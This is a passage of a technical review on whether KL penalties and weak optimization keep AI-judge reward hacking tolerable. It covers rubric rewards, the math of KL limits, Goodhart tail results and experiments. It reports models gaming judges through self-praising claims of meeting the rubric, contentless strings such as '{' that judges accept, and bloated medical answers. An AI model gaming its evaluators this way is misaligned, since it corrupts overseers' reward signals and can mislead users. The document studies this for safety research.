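# Whether KL regularization and shallow optimization make judge biases tolerable

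## AI judges as a source of training reward, and the claim about weak optimization

Companies usually finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model answers many prompts, something scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. At first the scores came from people who compared pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers began to use another language model instead. An *AI judge* is a language model whose scores or preferences serve as the reward for training another model. Training with this reward is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

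AI judges make errors, and a model can raise its score by exploiting those errors instead of learning the task. RLAIF has nonetheless not ruined the commercial systems that use it. One explanation is that developers optimize only weakly against the judge, so the model never changes enough to exploit the judge's errors. The *weak-optimization claim* is the stronger view that this is the only reason AI judges have been good enough for commercial use.

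### From prompt to updated model

The model being trained is called the *policy*. Developers measure how far it drifts from the *reference model*, which is the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training step. The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, scored every answer. An algorithm then updated the policy's weights based on the scores, and the next step began with the updated policy.

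The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. GRPO takes the scores of all the answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely, so a group in which every answer gets the same score provides no training signal.

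The judge can enter this loop in two ways. In the older one, it compares answers before reinforcement learning starts. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a language model two answers to a provocative prompt and asked which was less harmful under a written principle, drawn at random from a list of 16. They collected 182,831 of these AI comparisons, added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and fitted a separate reward model to the mixture. That reward model, not the original judge, scored the policy during training.

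A reward model of this kind goes stale during training because it learned from the starting policy's answers, and the policy's later answers resemble those less and less. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried having the judge score each new answer directly. They asked it for a rating from 1 to 10, averaged the ten possible ratings weighted by the probability the judge gave each, and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. When both methods used judges of the same size, human raters on a summarization task preferred the policy trained this way to one trained through a reward model 60% of the time.

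Direct scoring has since become more structured. A *rubric reward* is a reward computed from an AI judge's verdicts on a written checklist. Gunjal and colleagues had a stronger model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, with a reference answer to work from, and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

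$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds it met and 0 if not. A variant that gave the judge the whole checklist and asked for a single rating did better still. On HealthBench, a test made of medical conversations, it beat training on a bare 1-to-10 rating by up to a relative 31%. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats rubrics as the step that extended this training to domains without checkable answers. Rubrics also add ways for the reward to be wrong. *CARE* (2026), a method for rewriting rubrics during training, distinguishes criteria with loopholes from checklists that omit something. A judge that applies the checklist faithfully will reward responses that exploit either flaw.

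### What judges get wrong

Because the score used in training, the *proxy reward*, may be wrong, researchers check the result against a more trusted *gold score*, which is used only for that purpose. The terms come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one fixed reward model in place of human raters and trained policies against imperfect imitations of it. As the policies moved away from the reference model, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which the two move in opposite directions. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same textbook, distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. An overoptimized policy has become better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy was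 never quite the right measure.

A *judge bias* is a systematic error in a judge's scoring, and *judge exploitation* is when the policy raises its score through such errors rather than through better answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias term and random noise. The known biases they survey include favoring long answers, flattery, particular formats and answers that praise themselves. In an early case, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that policies they trained for too long became overly harsh, or added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts.

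A model can learn to praise itself in most of its answers without anyone planting the behavior. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on science questions with rubric rewards. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for commenting on their own correctness, structure or compliance with the rubric. When asked to derive a probability distribution from physics, the model described a derivation, wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks. The same judge could discount such claims when told to give them no credit, and regrading the flagged answers this way lowered the model's average score from 0.830 to 0.404.

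Judges can also reward responses that contain almost no text. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed during a training run that their policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", which the judge marked correct. They then ran a static probe, with no training involved, in which they gave each judge a question, the correct reference answer and one of ten fixed responses that contained no solution, such as a blank space or a colon.

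| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last row shows a judge that Zhao and colleagues trained after adding 20,000 contentless opening sentences, labeled as wrong, to its training data. The rates depend on the prompt as well as the judge. When the researchers showed Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the reference answer, without the question, its average rate on grade-school math fell from 87.6% to zero.

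The best-known of these strings, a lone "{", comes from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), in which Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge for math answers. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on a fixed test set, but a policy trained against it learned to answer with a single "{" or with long gibberish. After about 450 training iterations, the judge's scores diverged from those of GPT-4o, which served as the gold score. The model before fine-tuning was less accurate and also failed the static probes, but no policy exploited it in their runs.

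Some newer judges still have this problem. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two judges released in 2026 with 14 strings on 471 math problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" as the correct answer on 84.7% of the problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% and "True" on 0.4%, and never accepted the other 12 strings.

### Noise and exploitable bias

A high error rate does not by itself make a judge dangerous to train against. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers, both programs and AI judges, and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Errors are random if, among equally correct answers, they don't depend on what the answer looks like. Random errors multiply the training signal by one minus the rate of wrong acceptances minus the rate of wrong rejections. A judge that passes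 a fifth of the bad answers and fails a fifth of the good ones keeps 60% of the signal, and the policy mostly just learns more slowly. In one study they cite, a model trained on math with the rewards of 40% of questions reversed still reached 72.0% accuracy, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Tolerance varies, though, and another model collapsed with 30% reversed.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared random errors with an AI judge's errors in code training. When they randomly reversed the verdicts on whole groups of answers, at rates up to 20%, the average result stayed within one percentage point of clean training, though their confidence intervals allow for larger losses. When a 4-billion-parameter AI judge replaced the unit tests, the policy peaked at 0.704, against 0.900 with the real tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it reached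 0.871. The two judges differ in both how often they err and what kinds of errors they make, and each result comes from one run, so we can't tell which difference caused the smaller judge's worse result.

A policy cannot exploit every systematic bias in its judge. Lee and colleagues found that judges comparing two answers favor one position. The policy does not choose where its answer appears, so it cannot learn to exploit this bias, and the researchers canceled the effect by asking the judge twice with the order swapped. A bias becomes exploitable when the policy can produce the feature that triggers it and does so often enough for training to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

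Lyu and colleagues used this to predict which string would take over first during training. They multiplied how often the starting policy produces a string by how often the judge accepts it, and called the product exposure. Exploitation occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs, and in all 12 the string with the highest exposure took over first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right string in six. Every case came from hard prompts, where an accepted trick is often the only success in its group and counts for about 2.6 times as much under GRPO as on easy prompts. However, exploitation appeared only after the researchers planted the strings in the policy's earlier training. Without planting, the policy produced one of them in 19 of 174,760 answers, and three control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

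### The claim in five premises

Developers have three ways to limit optimization against a judge. A *KL penalty* lowers the reward by a coefficient β times the *KL divergence*, which measures in nats how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. Early stopping ends the run before the gold score starts to fall, or returns to a version of the policy from before it fell. In human spot checks, people read samples of the policy's answers and look for behavior that the judge wrongly rewards. *Optimization strength* is how far training pushes the policy toward high judge scores. It can be measured in KL divergence, training steps or samples searched.

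The weak-optimization claim then rests on five premises:

1. AI judges have learnable errors.
2. Strong optimization against a fixed judge finds them.
3. Commercial training optimizes only weakly.
4. That weakness, and nothing else, has kept the damage tolerable.
5. More capable systems will need stronger optimization.

Premise 1 is well supported for many judges, though not for every judge and every trick. Premise 2 has good support as a tendency. Wang, Hao and colleagues added known biases to a judge in eight settings, and the policy exploited them in six, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, it had not found the bias by the end of the run. Premise 5 is a forecast, and the claim's importance depends on it. If all five premises hold, commercial experience with AI judges is weak evidence of how they will fare under harder training. Developers would then need a *robust overseer*,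 one whose judgments stay accurate when a capable model is trained hard to obtain its approval. Much work on *scalable oversight* aims to produce one, using methods such as debate between models that are meant to let weaker overseers supervise more capable models.

Premises 3 and 4 are the hardest to establish. Premise 3 concerns training runs inside companies, and outsiders can check it only against what the companies disclose. Premise 4 is harder still, because it requires ruling out every other cause. KL regularization and shallow optimization plausibly help, but the word "only" in the claim means that without them the damage would have been intolerable, whatever else developers did.

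Several other causes are plausible. Developers can repair a judge, as Zhao and colleagues did with their 20,000 extra examples, or rewrite a rubric once somebody notices the loophole. Much of a judge's error may be noise, and the policy may almost never find the tricks that would work. The self-praise experiment also suggests that other causes matter. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained a second policy against the same judge for the same 600 steps, but first had it imitate a stronger model's word-by-word probabilities on the policy's own drafts. The keyword search flagged 1.7% of its answers, compared with 75.2% for the first policy, and stricter grading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Most of the difference therefore came from the policies' starting points.

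The control runs of Lyu and colleagues used no KL penalty and showed no exploitation, which seems to suggest that a judge can hold up without the penalty. A defender of the claim can reply that 300 steps on a small model is also weak optimization. That is a fair reply, but if every run without exploitation is called weak because it had none, premise 4 becomes true by definition. Testing the premise requires measuring optimization strength separately from the outcome, then looking for policies that developers optimized strongly against a flawed judge and that still turned out well.

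## What a limit on KL divergence guarantees and what it does not

The weak-optimization claim rests partly on mathematics: which kinds of judge exploitation a small KL divergence rules out, and which it allows.

### The penalized objective and its solution

Take a single prompt. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the probability that the reference model gives it. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is

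$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the policy often gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. It is infinite if the policy gives an answer that the reference model could never give. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, see this as a safety advantage, because a policy at finite divergence can never do what was impossible for the reference model. But language models give almost every string some small probability, so this rules out few answers.

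With the penalty, training maximizes the expected score minus β times the divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r(y)$ is the judge's score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which gives the score once, at the end of the answer, and applies part of the KL penalty at each token.

The best policy has a simple form. Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, both terms fit under one logarithm:

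$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators do not add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z - \beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to one. This requires a finite $Z$, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that an upper limit on the scores is enough to ensure it.

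*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets the result of training with a KL penalty as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the scores as the evidence. On this view, a judge's error is false evidence, and a smaller penalty coefficient β gives it more weight. With no penalty, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring answers.

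Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another shows how their odds change. *GARDO* (2025), a method for training image generators, uses this form:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Only the score gap relative to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A value such as β = 0.1 therefore means little without the scale of the scores.

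### A common exploit and a rare one

Suppose a judge gives all ordinary answers the same score and scores answers containing some exploit 0.5 higher. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the exploit's odds by $e^5$, or about 148. At β = 0.02 the factor is $e^{25}$, about 72 billion.

| Exploit's starting rate | Share of outputs at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.02 | Divergence if every answer uses it |
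|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | over 99.99% | 4.6 nats |
| One in a million | 0.015% | over 99.99% | 13.8 nats |

The last column is log(1/q), where q is the starting rate. This is the smallest KL divergence at which a policy can use the exploit every time.

A KL limit thus guards against rare exploits much better than common biases. If a judge favors long answers and three in ten of the reference model's answers are already long, a policy can make all of its answers long with a KL divergence of 1.2 nats. Even for rare exploits, the protection grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. The 1% exploit reaches half of all outputs when β falls to 0.109, and the one-in-a-million exploit does so at 0.036, so an exploit 10,000 times rarer requires a β only three times lower.

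The result also depends on the prompt. On a hard prompt, ordinary answers may score 0 while the exploit scores 1. The gap is then 1 instead of 0.5, so at β = 0.1 the exploit's odds rise 22,000-fold, and an exploit that began as one in a million outputs makes up about 2% of outputs.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a mathematical model of training on noisy rewards. When the noise is so bad that the reward favors bad answers, any positive β still prevents them from taking over completely, but as β shrinks, training settles arbitrarily close to a complete takeover.

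### Penalty, cap and divergence reached

The penalty coefficient β alone does not determine how far the policy moves from the reference model. At β = 0.1, the best policy in the example is 2.1 nats away if the exploit is common, but only 0.0006 nats away if it is rare. A real run may also end well before it reaches the best policy. A short run with no penalty can stay closer to the reference model than a long run with one, so an outsider who knows only a developer's β knows little about the optimization strength.

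A cap works differently, because it fixes the largest permitted divergence and leaves training free to spend it on anything. For any behavior with starting rate q, a policy within K nats of the reference model can show it in at most this share of outputs:

$$\frac{K + \log 2}{\log(1/q)}$$

The bound holds for every judge, however flawed, but it is useful only when K is well below log(1/q). A cap of 4.6 nats lets the policy use the 1% exploit in every answer, or the one-in-a-million exploit in 38% of answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a penalty with a suitable β is equivalent to a cap. That β depends on the judge and the prompts. For the rare exploit, a cap of 4.6 nats corresponds to β ≈ 0.0375, a much weaker penalty than the β of 0.1 that kept the exploit to 0.015% of answers.

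Cohen and colleagues trained a model to play a teacher talking to a simulated student, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. With a fixed KL penalty per token, the reward outweighed the penalty once the model had found a high-scoring strategy. A penalty large enough to prevent this also kept the model from learning at all. They switched to a hard cap on the KL divergence of a whole 256-token conversation. At 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. At 10 nats, it did so part of the time. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the untrained model over the 10-nat policies 85% of the time and over the 20-nat policies 89% of the time.

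Staying silent added little KL divergence because most of the increase came from the first few empty replies. After those, the reference model also predicted silence, so further empty replies added almost none. Twenty nats over 256 tokens is only 0.08 nats per token, which looks like a small change. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

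They also question whether the reference model is a safe anchor. A policy within 10 nats of it can use, in every conversation, a pattern that the reference model produces only once in 22,000. They doubt that human teachers fall silent like this even that often. A model that imitates people must leave some probability for simple behavior it has not seen them rule out, and training can then amplify that behavior. They prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator would also have this weakness, and that more training data would reduce it only extremely slowly. Nobody can run this idealized algorithm, so the experiment supports the theorem only indirectly.

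### A measure that penalizes rarity more

KL divergence is a weak guard against rare outputs because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose chi-squared divergence instead, which averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right]$$

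Always using the 1% exploit gives a chi-squared divergence of 99, and always using the one-in-a-million exploit gives 999,999. A chi-squared cap of 99, like the corresponding KL cap, allows the common exploit in every answer. But it limits the rare exploit to about 1% of answers, where the KL cap allowed 38%.

Chi-squared divergence also comes with a guarantee about true quality. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward on the reference model's outputs, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

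$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the right-hand side is above zero, the policy has truly improved. To use the bound, a developer has to know ρ, which requires some trusted scores. A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), derives a modified chi-squared penalty from the same kind of assumption.

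In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, having a penalty mattered more than which measure it used. They trained language models against a small reward model and scored them with a larger one. The reference model scored 16.37 on the larger one, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each, the KL penalty reached 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs.

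### Equal divergence, unequal exploitation

Best-of-n sampling optimizes against a judge without training. The reference model writes n answers, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. A standard formula for its KL divergence from the reference model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proved that this formula gives an upper bound that is not always exact, and Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derived matching bounds for other divergences. In the worked example, best-of-1,000 against the 1% exploit reaches only 4.6 nats, because about ten of the thousand answers tie for the top score.

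A KL divergence that is safe for one optimization method may not be safe for another. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, so with n = 1,000 the one-in-a-million exploit appears in at most 0.1% of outputs. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could use it in 48% of outputs at the same divergence of 5.9 nats.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reached the same conclusion from experiments in 2022. Its authors found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it, and they warned against using KL to compare methods. Within one method the pattern was regular. With $d = \sqrt{D}$, the gold score followed

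$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where the researchers fitted a and b separately for each method. They chose these formulas because they matched the data and did not derive them from theory. The best-of-n formula did pass one real test: they fitted it on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The formula for reinforcement learning gives the point where overoptimization begins. Its slope is $a - b - b\log d$, which reaches zero at

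$$d = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad D = e^{2(a/b-1)}$$

Raising a/b by 1 multiplies the divergence at the peak by about 7.4. Larger reward models had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so their gold scores peaked at a larger divergence and reached a higher value. The policy's size mattered little, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on the divergence the policy had reached. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold score. It made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, KL regularization and shallow optimization amount to the same safeguard.

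The same curve describes methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained summarization models at seven values of β, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. Performance rose then fell as the permitted divergence grew, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted well. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the curve's exact shape is uncertain.

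### How the useful divergence grows with data

The 2022 experiments showed that more comparisons make a reward model safer to optimize against, but gave no clear rule for how much safer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the largest achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

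$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The proof assumes that the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the reference model can then raise its average gold score by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, whatever it has learned. A second limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others. The policy therefore cannot expect to beat the best of 2M random draws, which is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ above average. The smaller limit applies, so raising K beyond roughly log M allows no further gain.

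The useful divergence therefore grows slowly with data. Going from M = 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times the data supports about twice the divergence. The researchers tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so this result doesn't establish the exact form. The results for larger reward models fit $\sqrt{\log M}$ better. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, without reinforcement learning.

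The theory explains why gains stop, but not why the gold score falls afterwards. Its ideal reward model estimates as well as the data allow, so its scores are right on average and more optimization does no harm. The theory also assumes that the labels are correct apart from random noise. When a biased AI judge supplies the comparisons, a larger M makes the reward model match the judge more closely, biases included. The rule would then allow more divergence even though the labels are no more accurate. For a judge that scores answers directly, there is no M.

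### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what kind of error a KL limit can handle. It models the proxy reward U as true quality V plus an error X. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

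If errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, a KL limit does not guarantee that a policy with a higher reward gives better answers. For any target reward and any divergence above zero, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, it can hardly change when the divergence is that small, so the policy's answers stay about as good as the reference model's, however high the reward.

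The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of answers scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these answers scores at least t, so together they raise the average score by about c or more. If $F(t)$ is the reference model's probability of exceeding t, the divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the required KL divergence shrinks toward zero as the threshold t rises. If c = 10 and $F(t) = 1/t^3$, a gain of at least 10 requires 0.15 nats at a threshold of 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at a threshold of one million. With the light tail $F(t) = e^{-t}$, the same gain requires close to 10 nats at either threshold.

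If the error X and the quality V are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then quality rises without limit as β approaches zero, because high scores come partly from real quality. When X and V are both normally distributed, the share of any gain in score U that comes from quality is the variance of V divided by the variance of U. Independent errors of this kind make optimization less effective but never harmful.

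*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the error decides whether optimizing a measure can backfire. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality and models optimization as selecting answers above a rising score threshold. With normal distributions, quality still rises as long as it varies more than the error does. If the error varies more, quality can fall. For example, with a quality variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, each extra point of score lowers quality by a quarter of a point. In a heavy-tailed case where large errors went with poor answers, selection drove quality to its minimum.

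### Whether AI judges fit the theorems

Scores from an AI judge that rates from 1 to 10, or from a rubric that gives rewards between 0 and 1, cannot have a heavy tail because they have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues agree that capping the reward prevents the catastrophic case, but they add that a cap can create other errors. For example, a stock-trading system could earn the same reward for a large profit as for an enormous one.

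By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can change by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence in nats. At 0.02 nats, neither the average judge score nor the average true quality can change by more than 0.1, whatever the judge's errors. At 2 nats the bound is 1, which is the whole scale, so it no longer rules out any change.

Reward models fitted to an AI judge's comparisons usually have no fixed maximum, so the tail of their scores has to be measured. Kwa and colleagues examined Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model from a project that used AI feedback. Its scores on 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Their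 search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, but they found no sign that the catastrophic case applies.

The reassuring theorem does not apply to AI judges either, because it requires errors that are independent of quality. A judge that marks answers only as right or wrong can overrate only wrong answers and underrate only right ones, so its errors depend on quality. The contentless strings that some judges accept are an extreme case, with the lowest possible quality and the largest possible error.

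Light tails do not remove the need for independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but makes large random errors on middling ones. Almost all the highest scores then go to middling answers that the judge overrated by chance. They state that average quality ends up at zero, the starting level. The normal tail puts it one standard deviation higher, but it is still capped. They suspect that dependence of this general kind explains why the gold score fell in the 2022 experiments, even though the reward models in their own tests looked light-tailed.

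A KL penalty also does not favor a correct answer over an exploit with the same score. The best policy multiplies the probability of both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the reference model. If the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time and produces an accepted exploit 1% of the time, exploits remain one in 21 of the accepted answers. On a harder problem that it solves 0.1% of the time, with the same exploit rate, exploits make up ten of every 11. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy gives some probability to every answer the reference model could give. The penalty therefore never removes an exploit completely.

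*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a fixed checker that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. The paper shows that no method using only the policy and the checker's verdicts, including KL regularization, can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. The proof compares two worlds in which the correct answers and the accepted errors trade places. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so the training records are identical, and an update that reduces errors in one world reduces correct answers in the other. The paper therefore adds audits that reveal whether some of the accepted answers are correct. Because the proof concerns worst-case guarantees, a KL penalty may still help in practice if the reference model happens to favor correct answers.

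Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL regularization alone cannot explain why RLHF has succeeded with imperfect rewards. Their theorems support this in a limited sense. They show that a KL limit protects quality only when the errors or the reference model also have favorable properties, but they do not show that the penalty was unnecessary.

This counts against premise 4 as stated, that weak optimization alone has kept the damage tolerable. At the same β of 0.1, one exploit in the worked example made up over 60% of outputs and the other stayed at 0.015%, and they differed only in how often the reference model had produced them. Unless the divergence is so small that the policy hardly changes, a KL limit works only if the exploits are also rare in the reference model's outputs. A defender of the premise can still claim that limited optimization was necessary, even if it was not sufficient. The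 mathematics does not settle this, and testing it requires experiments that change the penalty while keeping the judge and the reference model the same.

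## Whether KL penalties stop judge exploitation in experiments

Four recent studies trained policies against AI judges with and without a KL penalty, and their results conflict. In one study, the penalty gave no protection. In another, it protected quality mostly by keeping the policy from changing. In a third, training collapsed without the penalty but not with it, and in a fourth, training went better without it. The penalty seems to help most when good answers can earn as much reward as the exploit.

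### Where the penalty failed to protect quality

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, built a controlled version of the problem. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, rated answers to many kinds of instruction from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those ratings, then used GRPO to train policies against these smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

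Some of these judges were *non-reasoning judges*, which output only a score. Every policy trained against one ended in severe overoptimization. Most reached the top score of 9 from the training judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall.

The researchers tested the KL penalty on one pairing, the 14-billion-parameter judge with a Llama-3.1-8B policy. They compared no penalty with β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and reported similar exploitation at every value. They also wrote that policies earned high scores from the training judge when β was larger than 0.01. A stronger penalty should make that harder, so "larger" may be a slip for "smaller". The penalty shows no benefit under either reading. If "smaller" was meant, strong penalties reduced the proxy reward without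 protecting the gold score, and if "larger" is correct, even strong penalties barely restrained the policy.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the KL penalty on medical advice. Its main policy, Qwen3-4B, trained for 300 steps on a standard rubric reward. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored its answers in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench criteria written for each question, the same kind of checklist that training rewards. *Appropriateness* is the score on physician-written criteria that training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

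Without a KL penalty, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In one answer about an emergency, the advice to call 911 did not appear until after 2,165 characters. Two judges compared answers without seeing any rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 94%.

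The researchers repeated the training with three penalty coefficients for both the standard rubric and ProRubric, their own way of combining the criteria. Each result for a trained model is an average over three runs.

| β | Standard rubric: appropriateness | Standard rubric: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
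| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 54.1 | 26.6 |

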